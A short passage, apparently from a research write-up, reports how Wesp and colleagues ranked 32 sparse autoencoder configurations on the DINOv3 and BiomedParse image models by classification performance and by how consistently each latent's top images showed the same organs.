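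Wesp and colleagues also compared 32 SAE configurations of different widths and sparsities on each image model. They ranked them by classification performance and by how consistently the images that most strongly activated each latent showed the same organs. Here, too, the most consistent configuration was not the best for classification, ranking eleventh for DINOv3 and twelfth for BiomedParse. In both models, it was among the sparser configurations.
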